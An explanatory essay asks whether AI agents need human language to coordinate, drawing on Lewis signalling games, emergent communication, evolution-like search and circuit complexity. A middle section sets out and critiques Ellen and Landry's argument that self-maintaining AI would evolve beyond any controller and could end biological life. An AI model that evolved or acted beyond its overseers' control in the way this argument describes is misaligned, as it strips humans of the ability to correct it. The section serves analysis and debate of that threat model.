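# Do AI systems need natural language to coordinate, or could evolution-like search do without it?

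## What the question asks: coordination, signals and language

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that act in the same setting, often on a shared task. Many such groups now run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Their agents coordinate mostly by writing to one another in English or another human language. People disagree about whether coordination requires this. Some argue that autonomous systems cannot act together without something like language, and that natural language processing (NLP), a machine's ability to interpret and produce human language, is therefore necessary. Others argue that human language has no special place, because selection works on every computation and every physical connection between machines, and simple logic gates can already compute anything computable.

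The answer depends on what "language" and "need" mean. The claim that two robots need language may mean that they must use English, or only that one must be able to signal to the other. It could also mean that coordinating without language is logically impossible, that it is possible but less efficient, or that the particular job requires language.

### Agents, channels and messages

An agent is a system, here usually a program, that takes in information and chooses actions. Agents coordinate when they choose actions that work together and the best choice for each depends on what the others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner at one of two restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. Meeting at either restaurant is a Nash equilibrium, a combination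 of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Since the payoff for meeting is the same at both, each person has to choose based on where they expect the other to go.

Coordinating does not always mean doing the same thing. In *Convention for One* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor contrasts this kind of game with one in which the players must take different actions, as when one dancer steps forward and the other steps back. Players also sometimes prefer slightly different outcomes. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a phone call drops and each party would like the other to call back and pay, though both would rather pay than not talk at all.

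A channel is any route by which one agent's state can affect another's. Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* retells David Hume's case of two people in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke through small adjustments, without discussing the pace. Each can feel the other's stroke in the motion of the boat, so the boat is a channel, although neither rower is trying to tell the other anything. "Message" is a narrower term, meaning a signal whose main use is to inform or direct another agent. If one rower called out the strokes, the calls would be messages.

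Private information is what one agent knows and the others do not. The two diners have none about their situation, since both know the restaurants and the payoffs. Each diner is missing only the other's choice. Many tasks are harder because one agent knows the facts and another has to act on them.

### The Lewis signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis studied a simple problem of this sort in his book *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One* describes the smallest version, which has two states of the world, two signals and two acts. A sender observes the state and gives a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and acts. Both get 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise.

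Suppose a wall has a left door and a right door. Exactly one is open at a time, and each is open half the time. The first robot can see which door is open, but the second robot, which has to go through, cannot. The first robot carries a lamp that it can turn red or green, and neither robot gains or loses anything from the colour itself. The first robot needs a rule that gives a colour for each door, and the second needs a rule that gives a door for each colour. Each robot has four possible rules, so there are sixteen pairings. The table shows how often the second robot gets through under each one.

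| First robot's rule | Second robot: red = left, green = right | Second robot: red = right, green = left | Second robot: always left | Second robot: always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left open: red. Right open: green | always | never | half the time | half the time |
| Left open: green. Right open: red | never | always | half the time | half the time |
| Always red | half the time | half the time | half the time | half the time |
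| Always green | half the time | half the time | half the time | half the time |

Two codes succeed every time, as long as both robots use the same code. One pairs red with the left door and green with the right, and the other swaps the colours. If the robots use different codes, the second robot walks into the closed door on every attempt, which is worse than ignoring the lamp. The robots can also get stuck. If the first always shows red and the second always goes left, they succeed half the time, and no single change to either robot's rule raises that figure.

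Lepore and Stone illustrate the same structure with the story of Paul Revere, in which the sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if by sea. The reverse code would have worked just as well, as long as Revere knew it. They also point out that the meaning of such a signal is coarse. One lantern can mean that the British are coming by land, or that Revere should prepare the land defences, or both. Similarly, "the left door is open" and "go left" are equally good translations of a red lamp.

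A designer can install a shared code in both parties, or the parties can agree on one in words. Agreement cannot be how all codes began, because the first agreement would have needed a language already. Bertrand Russell made this point in 1921 by picturing "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" who meet to settle what to call a cow. Lewis answered that a convention needs no agreement. The parties try whatever occurs to them, some attempts succeed by luck or because one option stands out, and each success is a precedent for the next occasion. Lepore and Stone add that a code can also be inherited. Honeybees signal the direction and distance of nectar by patterns of movement, and individual bees may have little choice but to do so.

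The sender and receiver can be the same person at different times. O'Connor gives the example of a woman who tends to forget whether she has taken her nightly pill, so she starts tipping over the bottle to show that she has. She could equally have used the upright bottle as the sign. The bottle is a message she leaves in her surroundings to read later, and a program can similarly leave a file for its own next run.

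### Four meanings of "language"

Language ordinarily means human language, such as English, Mandarin or a sign language. Using one, the first robot would tell the second that the left door is open, and it could use the same vocabulary to report a flood or a broken wheel. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of codes that artificial agents develop for themselves, describes the six levels into which linguists divide human language: the range of possible sounds, the distinct units, the words built from them, sentence structure, literal meaning and the effect of context. The lamp has two signals, each with a use, and no sentence structure.

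A language-like code lies somewhere between the two. It is a shared system of discrete signals that combine by rule to express new meanings, whether or not people can read it. For example, the robots could be in a building with several floors, and the first robot could have a second lamp, so that the upper lamp shows the floor and the lower lamp shows the door. A receiver that has seen "blue, green" and "yellow, red" can act correctly on "blue, red" the first time it appears, if it has learned what each lamp stands for. Such a code is called compositional because the meaning of the whole follows from its parts and their arrangement.

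Even more loosely, people use "language" for any signal at all, so the single lamp counts as language too. Peters and colleagues describe communication at its most basic as a transfer or exchange of signals that someone can interpret as information. They include unintended signals, such as uncontrolled bodily reactions, and cite the axiom that "one cannot not communicate". It is hard to deny that coordination involves communication under such a wide definition, but we can conclude little from this about whether it requires English.

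The remaining case is coordination with no signal. If the left door were open nine times in ten, a second robot that always went left would get through that often without the lamp. A second robot that could see the doors would not need the lamp either. But O'Connor notes that in a signalling game the absence of a signal can carry information, as a dark lamp does when both robots take it to mean "right". The second robot could also follow the first robot's wheel tracks, which carry information even though the first robot did not make them to inform anyone. Peters and colleagues call the information in agents' positions implicit communication and leave it out of their survey.

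The claim that NLP is necessary concerns the first of these meanings, human language. If the second robot must somehow learn which door is open, it needs a signal or a better view of the doors, but it takes a further argument to show that it needs English. This gap is easy to miss because the word "language" covers both signals and English. Peters and colleagues make a related distinction between two fields of research. In NLP, researchers train models to learn an existing human language from text, while researchers in emergent communication give agents a task and no code, then study the signalling the agents develop through training or evolution.

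### Three senses of "necessary"

In the strictest sense, something is necessary for coordination if no possible set of agents could coordinate without it. A claim that something is necessary in this sense is a claim about logic, so one counterexample refutes it, however artificial it is and however long it took to build.

An engineer is more likely to mean that language is required to coordinate with realistic resources. Some arrangement of circuits might coordinate well without it, but no practical amount of search or training would find that arrangement. With two doors and two colours there are only sixteen pairings to try, but the number grows very quickly as states and signals are added. Counterexamples from small games do not refute this version of the claim, which depends on how the resources needed to find a solution grow with the task and whether language reduces them.

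Language may also be required only for certain tasks or partners. Robots from different manufacturers may not share a code. If two manufacturers each pick one of the two lamp codes by tossing a coin, there is an even chance that their codes differ. Every mixed pair will then fail at every door, and the robots will need a way to discover and fix the mismatch. A new task can also go beyond what a code covers. If both doors are shut and the only way through is a window, the lamp code has no signal for that. Partners may also have different goals. A first robot that wanted the open door for itself would have a reason to show the wrong colour, and Lepore and Stone note that where interests do not entirely coincide, agents may hide information, send unreliable signals and distrust the ones they receive. Someone can therefore consistently hold that language is unnecessary in the strict sense but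 indispensable in cases like these.

### Language as channel and language as source

Language can enter a group of agents as the channel, when the agents send each other sentences, or as the source of their abilities, when they acquire knowledge and skills by training on human text. Either can happen without the other. Two LLMs might exchange only lists of numbers from their internal workings, yet each would owe most of its competence to the books and web pages in its training data. Coordinating without words therefore doesn't show that a group could have done without language. An engineer could also program the door robots to transmit the English words "left" and "right" as fixed strings. The robots would be using the words merely as labels, and would understand them no better than they understand red and green.

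The type of channel also affects whether there are still several agents to coordinate. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish discrete communication, by single symbols or strings of symbols, from continuous communication, in which one neural network passes a list of real numbers to another. They argue that continuous communication makes the two agents parts of one larger network, with the list as one more layer. Each agent has access to the other's internal states, and during training corrections can pass from the receiver back into the sender. When the symbols are discrete and corrections can't pass between agents, each agent treats the other as part of its environment and learns only from whether the task succeeded, much as people do. The continuous case may not count as coordination between agents, because a group that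 has merged into one system no longer faces quite the problem that Lewis described.

### Evolution-like search

Evolution-like search finds designs by varying candidates and keeping those that do better. For the door robots, a candidate has four settings: the colour the first robot shows for each door, and the door the second robot chooses for each colour. The search might start with a pair that always fails because the first robot shows red for left and green for right, while the second reads red as right and green as left. A random change to one setting makes the first robot show red for the right door too. The second robot now goes right every time and succeeds half the time, so the search keeps the change. Another change makes the first robot show green for the left door. The pair now always succeeds, and nobody had to work out what the colours should mean.

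Gradient training, the usual method for neural networks, calculates how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect its error, then shifts all the numbers together in the direction that lowers the error. Evolution-like search needs only some way for better candidates to outlast worse ones, so it can also work on things like wiring, where there may be no gradient to follow.

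The process does not require anyone to want the robots to succeed. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on natural selection and AI, gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and those traits affect survival and reproduction. Individuals made of any material can meet these conditions. If robots that got stuck at the wall ran out of power, and robots that got through built others with the same settings, working codes would tend to spread without anyone scoring the robots.

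*Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, an essay about AI that could maintain itself without people, applies the idea of selection very broadly. It uses "code" to mean every stable configuration stored in the machines, in hardware or software. Selection has occurred wherever some of that code becomes more common than other code because of its effects in the world. The essay contrasts this with internal learning, in which a machine computes new code from its inputs and existing code. Internal learning produces new variants, and selection then acts on what those variants do outside the machine.

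Which traits spread depends partly on who or what does the selecting. *The Selfish Machine* calls it "domestication" when people with foresight choose AI systems for traits they want, such as docility, and "going feral" when systems reproduce and compete without human supervision. The door robots are domesticated as long as an engineer decides which pair to copy.

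## The argument for language and the argument from selection

Suppose both doors in the wall are shut, and the first robot finds an open window at the back of the building. The sill is too high for it to climb alone. The second robot is at the front and has never seen the window. The lamp has no signal for any of this. Cases like this are the best support for the view that autonomous systems need language.

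### The argument for language

The argument has three premises:

1. To act together on new tasks, agents must describe absent things, propose plans, divide the work and repair misunderstandings.
2. Only a compositional shared code lets them do this at reasonable cost.
3. Human language is the one such code already available.

If all three are true, agents that take on new tasks together need human language, and they need NLP in order to use it.

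In the window example, the first robot has to convey that there is a window and where it is, propose that one robot lift the other, settle which one lifts, and notice if its partner has gone to the wrong window. It could do some of this without describing anything. It could drive round to the front and lead the second robot to the spot. A standing rule that the heavier robot lifts would settle who lifts without discussion, and the robots could clear up misunderstandings by trial and error if a failed attempt did little harm. These substitutes don't help with something that nobody can point to yet, such as a flood expected tomorrow, or when the first mistake would destroy a robot. So the premise is true of some new tasks, mainly those that involve absent or future things and leave little room for practice.

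A compositional code needs far fewer signals than a code with a separate signal for every situation. Suppose a message has to give a floor, a door, an hour and a type of obstacle, with ten possibilities for each. A code with a separate signal for every situation needs 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 signals, while a compositional code needs 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40. The difference matters a lot for a learner that has to pick up each signal from experience. It matters less for machines with a common designer, who can copy a table of 10,000 entries into both robots in under a second.

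The compositional code still has an advantage over the table in situations nobody listed beforehand, provided they are new combinations of familiar parts. If none of the 40 signals stands for a window, the code fails just as the table does. English speakers who lack a word for a window can describe it as a hole in the wall with glass in it, then give it a name to use from then on. Any rival to human language would need a similar way to extend its vocabulary.

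By saying "only", the second premise also leaves out signals that are not discrete. The first robot could send a photograph of the window along with its position, which would convey a good deal about a scene that no designer had anticipated. But a photograph can't easily convey "there is no window on the east side" or "if I'm not back by noon, go without me". Plans are full of such negations and conditions, so combination by rule seems much harder to avoid in planning than in describing a scene.

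The third premise is false as it stands. Programming languages and formal logic are compositional codes, and both are already available. The first robot could send its partner a short program that makes it go to certain coordinates and raise its lifting arm to a certain height if both doors are shut. The program states its conditions exactly, and the second robot can run it without interpreting any English. But the program can refer only to things for which the robots share a symbol. Human language has words for almost everything people deal with, and an LLM trained on human text has already learned how people use them. People have also used human language to write the manuals, labels and laws that machines work among.

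A weaker premise is much more plausible: human language is the broadest ready-made code, and the one that the most potential partners can use. But this reflects what people have built so far and would change if agents developed a good code of their own. Someone who accepts the first two premises should conclude that agents need a compositional code to plan new tasks together, and that English is currently the easiest one to get, even if it suits LLMs badly in some ways.

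### What language did for humans

Humans talk, and they coordinate on a scale no other animal approaches, so their history looks like evidence for the argument for language. Two writers disagreed about how to interpret that history in an online exchange about general intelligence.

One argument credits language and cultural transmission. On this view, many animals already remember their experiences, form simple models of the world and try out strategies, and early humans did much the same. Language then let people pool what they had learned and pass it on, so ideas and tools accumulated over generations. The change looks sudden only when compared with the much longer span of evolution.

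This writer considers whether what sets humans apart from other animals is the mind's basic architecture, the algorithm it runs, or its content. Architecture seems an unlikely source because Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation a Turing machine can, requires very little. Memory and a simple control mechanism are enough in principle, and many animals seem to have both. The algorithm also seems unlikely, because the known methods for fully general planning are inefficient, and adding them to computers has improved results less than steadily accumulating specific techniques has. That leaves content, meaning all the concepts and rules of thumb a person has acquired, and language greatly increased how much of it each person could inherit.

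The other writer credits a general capacity to compute over representations, including planning with entirely new concepts. Suppose you lost all memory of tic-tac-toe, were told the rules, and had an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. You would probably win easily, because you could work out from the rules alone that the centre square is valuable. An animal that meets a new fruit, by contrast, learns in the same bite what the fruit is and whether it is good to eat. The writer argues that being told the rules would be useless to a mind that could not plan with unfamiliar concepts, so language presupposes the general capacity. The capacity is also of little use without new concepts, and language is one source of them.

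The defender of culture replied that animals can't learn a game from a description because they have no language, so this failure isn't evidence of how they plan. This is a fair reply, and it means that the same animal behaviour fits both accounts. A third participant asked why so few species have developed a sophisticated culture if ordinary animal learning is enough for language, and suggested that humans started with some small extra ability that culture then amplified. Another pointed to human hands, arguing that cleverness is more useful to a species that can use tools. The two main writers stopped without agreeing, and one said that further progress would probably take mathematical models and experiments.

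Both writers think language was hugely important for humans, but that does not mean machines need it. In the cultural account, language passed what one person had learned to others. People had no better way, because nobody can copy a skill directly from one brain to another. An engineer can copy a trained neural network together with everything it has learned, so a population of machines could accumulate skills without communicating with one another. The initial content might still come from human writing, as an LLM's does. In the other account, the important ability is planning with a new representation, which could equally be a sentence, a diagram or a list of numbers. Human history is therefore good evidence that accumulating knowledge requires some means of transfer, but weak evidence that the means has to be words.

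### The argument from selection

The opposing argument turns on what happens in machinery that nobody is instructing. Remmelt Ellen wrote the essay on AI that could maintain itself without people, and in *The Control Problem*, a related essay, credits the technical argument to Forrest Landry, a mentor of Ellen's. Their own conclusion is about safety. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the wider theory, describes it as the claim that artificial general intelligence would gradually change under evolutionary pressure to expand itself, until the Earth became uninhabitable for biological life. Someone can reject that conclusion and still accept what Ellen and Landry say about selection. Together with a fact about logic gates, it gives an argument against any special role for human language:

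1. Code, meaning any stable configuration stored in the machines, has effects in the world, and those effects change which code persists and spreads.
2. Selection acts on all such configurations of hardware and software, including those that no part of the system computed on purpose.
3. Machines exchange data far faster than people speak, so useful code can spread quickly between them.
4. Simple logic gates can compute anything computable, so for any computable way of coordinating there is some arrangement of gates that carries it out.

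If selection can find and spread such arrangements, machines can come to coordinate without ever putting anything into human language.

In a 2023 podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Landry describes a feedback loop of the kind in the first premise. People publish a chatbot's more interesting answers on the web, a crawler collects them, and they become training data for the chatbot's next version. Landry treats evolution here as a mathematical model that fits technology as well as organisms. The loop is slow and depends on people, who choose what to publish and what to train on.

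The loop would be more direct in machinery that maintained itself. Hardware wears out, so the machinery would have to keep building replacements. Some variants of the code would be better at keeping the hardware running or getting it rebuilt, and those variants would end up in more of the hardware. Ellen argues that evolution could fail to occur only if none of an enormous number of variants ever had the slightest advantage. That is a convincing reason to expect some selection, but it doesn't establish that the selection would be strong, since a variant with a tiny advantage may disappear for other reasons before it spreads.

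Ellen says code can persist by resisting damage where it is stored, helping the machine that holds it survive, or spreading copies to other machines. None of these requires the code to represent anything or inform anyone. Ellen gives the biological example of the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*. An infected rat stops fearing the smell of cat urine and approaches it, a cat eats the rat, and the parasite gains its next host. Selection produced this effect on the rat's brain, and no step in the process is a message in any ordinary sense. Ellen adds that successful code in machines need not be parasitic, because a variant could also spread by helping the code around it.

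The same process could in principle produce coordination. Suppose some self-maintaining machinery runs many data centres, each with one program that assigns computing jobs and another that controls the fans. One version of the job program pauses jobs briefly when the chips warm up, which is worthwhile only if the fans then speed up. One version of the fan program speeds up the fans at that point, which cools the chips properly only if the jobs pause. Hardware lasts longest in the centres that happen to have both versions. When the machinery builds a new centre, it copies the software of the centres that have run longest, so the pair spreads. The two programs now coordinate through the temperature of the chips without sending messages, because the heat is a by-product of computing and is not produced to inform either program.

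Neither program in this example has any advantage without the other. Ellen similarly argues that, for code in general, a variant's usefulness depends on what surrounds it. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects a person against malaria, two copies cause a debilitating disease, and the protection is useless where there is no malaria. A door robot's rule that red means left is likewise useful only if its partner shows red for left. Selection therefore has to produce parts that match, which is the problem Lewis studied, and it cannot test each part separately.

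This account comes closest to the question of language in its discussion of how fast machines communicate. Information moves quickly inside a computer because electrons or light carry it while the atoms stay in place, whereas a person has to move fingers or vocal cords. Ellen infers that the boundaries between artificial agents would blur. People find it natural to divide the world into separate individuals partly because so little information can pass between two human bodies. Ellen also places speech in a long series of ways to store and pass on information, from DNA and nerve signals through writing and print to copying between computers.

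On this view, language solves a problem that comes from having human bodies, and machines with fast connections may not have that problem. Describing such machines as agents in conversation would attribute a human limitation to them. But if the boundaries between the machines disappear, there may no longer be several agents to coordinate, as with Lazaridou and Baroni's merged networks.

Speed does not provide a shared code either. Two door robots with opposite lamp codes fail at every door, whether the lamp changes once a minute or a million times a second. The faster pair can run more trials and discover the mismatch sooner, as long as failures have minor consequences and the robots have some way to change their rules.

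### Objections to the selection account

Critics have pointed out that natural selection needs variation, while computers copy software almost perfectly. If a cosmic ray flips a bit, a computer can find and correct the error by comparing the damaged file with a reference copy. Ellen replies that copying errors are not the main source of variation. A machine that learns keeps producing new code from its inputs, and newly learned code has no reference copy. Copying errors are a poor source of improvements anyway, since random changes to complex, working code usually damage it. Besides mutating, bacteria acquire whole stretches of working DNA from one another. Exact copying even helps selection, because it preserves whatever has succeeded.

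That answers the part of the objection about variation. But if learning supplies the variants, selection depends on how good the learner is, and the learner may have acquired its abilities from human language. A version of the job program written by an LLM could spread by selection without any messages between machines, but it would exist partly because of the text people used to train the LLM.

One critic proposed a stronger safeguard, in which an unchanging core keeps many identical copies of itself and directs adaptable machines around it. Ellen answers that such redundancy works in aircraft because engineers know beforehand what has to stay safe and what counts as a failure. In a system that keeps learning, unchanged code can have new effects because everything connected to it has changed. This is a problem for long-term safety, but less of one for coordination in general, since an unchanging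 core could still coordinate the machines around it quite well for a long time.

Another objection is that a single unified AI would have no population for selection to act on. Ellen answers that any such system would consist of many parts that differ physically and wear out at different times, and that these parts and the code stored in them are the population. This is a good answer to the claim that there could be no selection, but the strength of selection would depend on who or what decides which parts to replace. If a central controller chose every replacement according to a plan, the parts would coordinate mainly because of the plan, and selection among them might add little.

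Another objection, raised by one critic, is that AI will develop by deliberate design. The critic saw no good reason to expect evolution to play much of a role in future AI, and considered it a rather poor method of optimisation, remarkable mainly because it needs no designer. Ellen replies by comparing a camera with an eye. A good camera has a higher resolution than an eye and can zoom in on distant objects, but it cannot heal a scratch, clean itself or assemble itself from nearby chemicals. The camera's designers worked on the properties they had in mind, while selection acted on everything about the eye that affected survival. Ellen expects design and selection to operate at the same time in self-maintaining machinery, with selection acting on whatever the designers and learning programs produce.

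The comparison is fair, but organisms had an immense amount of time to evolve eyes. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that selection would beat design on a new task.

Ellen and Landry also argue that no controller could keep up with selection. In the podcast interview, Landry said that a controller would have to know the inputs, model the system, simulate what it will do, assess the result, and prevent whatever is unacceptable. Ellen holds that a controller can do this for only a small share of its machines' effects on the world, whereas selection works through all of them. Jim Rutt, the interviewer, objected that engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will stand either, but they can make a collapse very unlikely. Landry answered that engineers have models that predict how a bridge will behave, but that nobody has comparable models for AI.

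Another critic thought that an intelligent system's ability to manage its own evolution would depend on the system and its world, and that in a simple enough world it clearly could do so. This seems right. The limits that Ellen and Landry describe make some unplanned change likely, but how much of it escapes control is an empirical question. One reader of *The Control Problem* similarly called its argument a plausible scenario rather than a strict proof. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary of the theory that Ellen helped edit, takes no position on whether the theory is true.

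The most damaging objection came from a critic who said that selection might be so weak, and advanced AI so good at correcting errors, that no effect would be measurable before the sun destroyed the Earth. Ellen's upper bound is the 3.4 billion years it took for life to evolve and for humans to become able to wipe themselves out. Ellen expects artificial evolution to be much faster, partly because code can spread across existing hardware without waiting for a new generation of it. Ellen puts the time to human extinction at no more than hundreds of years, and Landry also speaks of hundreds of years in the interview.

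Ellen admits being unable to calculate the rate, and supports the estimate with the exponential growth of energy use. If that growth continued, in less than 400 years the waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead. But growth in people's energy use doesn't show how fast selection would change machines.

The rate of spread depends heavily on what is being copied. Suppose a useful version of a program starts out in 1% of machines and leaves five copies for every four that its rival leaves. Each round of copying multiplies its ratio to the rival by 1.25, so it is in more than half of all machines after 21 rounds. That takes about a century if each round means replacing hardware every five years, but three weeks if the machines copy software every day. Both figures assume that the useful version already exists, and a pair of matching programs might take far longer to appear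 than to spread.

### Selection acts only on what exists

Ellen gives good reasons to believe that selection acts on every configuration present in the machines, whether or not anyone intended it. But "selection acts on all configurations" can also suggest that every possible configuration will eventually be tried, and nothing in the account supports that. Selection changes how common a variant is, so a way of coordinating that has never arisen cannot spread, however useful it would be.

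The universality of logic gates does not close this gap, because it guarantees that a suitable circuit is possible but does not show how long a search would take to find it. The writer who credited language for the human leap made the same point about computers. Very simple systems can be Turing-complete, but it can still be hard to find a program that makes them do what someone wants.

The order of the steps matters as well as their number. In *kh's Shortform*, a series of online notes, kh argues that training neural networks overwhelmingly produces structures that it can build up by small changes, each useful in itself. Other structures almost never appear, even when they are no more complex. In one simplified setting, how hard it is to learn a Boolean function, which turns yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output, depends on the largest single step the learner has to take.

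The door robots face the same difficulty when the first always shows red and the second always goes left, since no single change helps them. A search that accepts only improvements stays stuck there, but one that also accepts neutral changes, which neither help nor harm, can get out. The first robot might start to show green when the right door is open, which has no effect while its partner ignores the lamp. If the second robot then starts to go right on green, they succeed every time. Whether selection reaches the working code therefore depends on a neutral change in one robot lasting until the matching change appears in the other.

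Two agents that already share a language could make both changes together. The first robot could say, "I'll show green when the right door is open, so go right when you see it," and neither would have to keep up a useless habit in the meantime. Language has an advantage here, although a designer could also change both robots at once, as could a learning program with access to both. Ellen's account allows for changes of this size, since internal learning can alter a lot of code at once. How much selection can achieve without language therefore depends largely on what produces the variants and whether that source itself needs language.

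## Logic gates can compute anything, but what can search find?

The argument from selection relies on the fact that, for any computable way of coordinating, some arrangement of logic gates can carry it out. But this fact only covers what gates can do once something has arranged them. Claude Shannon's *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) distinguishes working out how a given circuit behaves, which is comparatively simple, from finding a circuit that behaves in a given way, especially the best one, which is generally harder.

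### From one gate to every Boolean function

A logic gate takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives an output of 0 or 1. The NAND gate, short for "not and", gives 0 when both of its inputs are 1, and gives 1 in the other three cases. Sending the same input to both sides of a NAND gate makes a NOT gate, which reverses its input:

| a | NAND(a, a) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Four NAND gates can compute it. In the table, u, v and w are the outputs of the first three gates, and the last column is the output of the fourth.

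| a | b | u = NAND(a, b) | v = NAND(a, u) | w = NAND(b, u) | NAND(v, w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A set of gates is functionally complete if an engineer can build every Boolean function from it. NAND is functionally complete by itself. A NAND followed by a NOT makes AND, and a NAND whose two inputs have each passed through a NOT makes OR. An engineer can then use AND, OR and NOT to build any function from its truth table. Each row where the output should be 1 gets an AND that gives 1 on that row only, using NOT on the inputs that are 0 there, and ORs join the ANDs together. For XOR, this gives "(NOT a AND b) OR (a AND NOT b)". The method always works because a truth table has a finite number of rows, but the number of rows doubles with each extra input.

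Logic gates can be made of almost anything. *Defining computation*, a chapter of Boaz Barak's textbook on theoretical computer science, describes gates made from transistors, DNA, marbles rolling through pipes, and swarms of crabs that merge when they meet. It also gives an example of Boolean logic produced by natural selection, the lac operon. This group of bacterial genes makes the enzymes for digesting lactose only if lactose is present and glucose is absent, which is an AND with one input reversed.

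The door robots need very little logic. If left and red are 0, and right and green are 1, each robot's rule turns one bit into another. One working code uses a plain wire in both robots, and the other uses a NOT gate in both. A single NAND gate can act as a NOT gate, so one per robot is enough.

### From circuits to computers

Functional completeness is weaker than Turing-completeness, because a circuit without loops has a fixed number of inputs. *Loops and infinity* (2019), a later chapter of Barak's textbook, illustrates this with parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Four copies of the XOR circuit compute the parity of five bits, but a sixth bit needs another copy, and no single circuit works for strings of every length. A program can do it with one copy by repeatedly combining a running result with the next bit until the string ends.

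This requires memory, and two NAND gates can store a bit if the output of each one feeds into the other. Call the outputs P and Q. Each gate also has a control input that normally stays at 1:

P = NAND(set, Q)

Q = NAND(reset, P)

While both controls are at 1, each gate gives the opposite of the other's output, so the pair can stay with P at 1 and Q at 0, or the other way round. If "set" drops to 0 for a moment, P becomes 1 and Q becomes 0, and they stay that way after "set" returns to 1. A brief drop in "reset" has the opposite effect. P therefore records which control dropped last. *Machines with Memory*, a chapter of John Savage's textbook on models of computation, points out that designing a special circuit for each task is impractical, and that memory lets a machine reuse the circuits it has.

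A fixed amount of memory is still not enough to check whether a string of any length reads the same backwards. A machine that reads the string once from left to right has to store the first half until it has seen the second, and a long enough first half won't fit. A Turing machine avoids this limit because its tape never runs out. At each step it reads one symbol, then follows a finite table of rules to write a symbol, update its internal state and move by at most one cell. Barak's example checks for even-length palindromes by crossing off matching symbols from the two ends, using five symbols and about a dozen states.

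A machine built from NAND gates is Turing-complete if it can loop and its memory can grow as needed. Real computers have finite memory, so they qualify only if we assume that someone can keep adding more. If the Church–Turing thesis is right that Turing machines can carry out every possible algorithm, then so can any Turing-complete machine. The thesis is widely believed, but nobody can prove it formally because "every possible algorithm" is an informal idea.

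### What follows for coordination

Logic gates and memory can run any group of agents whose rules for choosing actions are computable, whether or not the agents use language. Two LLMs that divide up a task in English are an example of gates coordinating, because LLMs run on chips made of logic gates. The universality of gates therefore doesn't show whether coordination requires language. Someone who believes it does can accept that NAND gates are universal and still argue that any gates capable of planning a new task together would have to implement something like a language.

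Universality also can't give an agent information that only another agent has. A circuit's output depends on its inputs and what it has stored. If the second door robot can't see the lamp, and nothing else it senses varies with the open door, its circuit has the same inputs and stored state whichever door is open. It will choose the open door half the time, however many gates it has.

There is also no guarantee that a suitable circuit will be small.

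### Most functions need enormous circuits

A Boolean function of n inputs has a truth table with 2^n rows, and the output in each row can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. One input gives four functions, which are the four rules available to each door robot. Three inputs give 256, and five give more than four billion.

Shannon used this fact to show that most functions need very large circuits, a result that Rossman and Li (2019), in *DeMorgan Circuits and Formulas*, date to 1949. The proof compares the number of functions with the number of small circuits. Beame (2008), in *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity*, gives a version for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each gate in a circuit with S gates is one of these three types, and each of its two inputs comes from one of the S gates, one of the circuit's n inputs, or a constant 0 or 1. This gives at most 3(S + n + 2)²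 possibilities for each gate. Multiplying these together for all S gates, allowing for the choice of output gate, and dividing by the number of ways to number the same gates shows that circuits with S gates can compute at most (12eS)^(S+1) different functions, where e is about 2.718.

That number is far below 2^(2^n) unless S is close to 2^n/n. The great majority of functions of 50 inputs therefore need about 20 trillion gates. Oleg Lupanov proved in 1958 that roughly 2^n/n gates are enough for any function, so the hardest functions need barely more gates than typical ones.

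But agents seldom need a typical function, whose truth table looks like a series of coin tosses, with no pattern that would allow a small circuit. Useful rules, such as comparing two numbers, usually have a pattern and often a small circuit. The counting argument also applies to language, because there are far fewer short English texts than functions of 50 inputs, so most of these functions have no short English description either. Shannon's result therefore doesn't favour language over gates. It shows only that most functions need impractically large circuits, even though gates can compute all of them.

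### How rare working codes are

For coordination, the more relevant count is how many of the possible codes work. In a signalling game with N states, N signals and N acts, where each state has its own correct act, the sender and receiver each have N^N possible rules, which makes N^(2N) pairings. In a perfect code, the sender uses a different signal for every state. There are N! such sender rules (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), and each one fixes the receiver's rule. The share of pairings that are perfect codes is therefore N!/N^(2N).

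| States, signals and acts | Possible pairings | Perfect codes | Chance that a random pairing is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 24 | 1 in 2,731 |
| 8 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 40,320 | 1 in 7 billion |
| 16 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 1 in 1.6 × 10^25 |

The chance for eight states is about 1.4 in 10 billion, but it is much higher if the states have parts and the code signals each part separately. Suppose the open door may be in the east or west wing, on the upper or lower floor, and on the left or right, which makes eight states. The first robot has three lamps, each red or green, so it has eight signals. If one lamp shows only the wing, another only the floor, and the third only the side, each lamp repeats the original two-door game and has a one in eight chance of working.

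If the robots earn a separate reward for each part, they can get the lamps right one at a time. Random guessing then takes eight attempts per lamp on average, or 24 for all three. If they earn a reward only when the second robot gets through the door, all three lamps have to be right at once, which takes 512 attempts on average. Both 24 and 512 are far smaller than seven billion.

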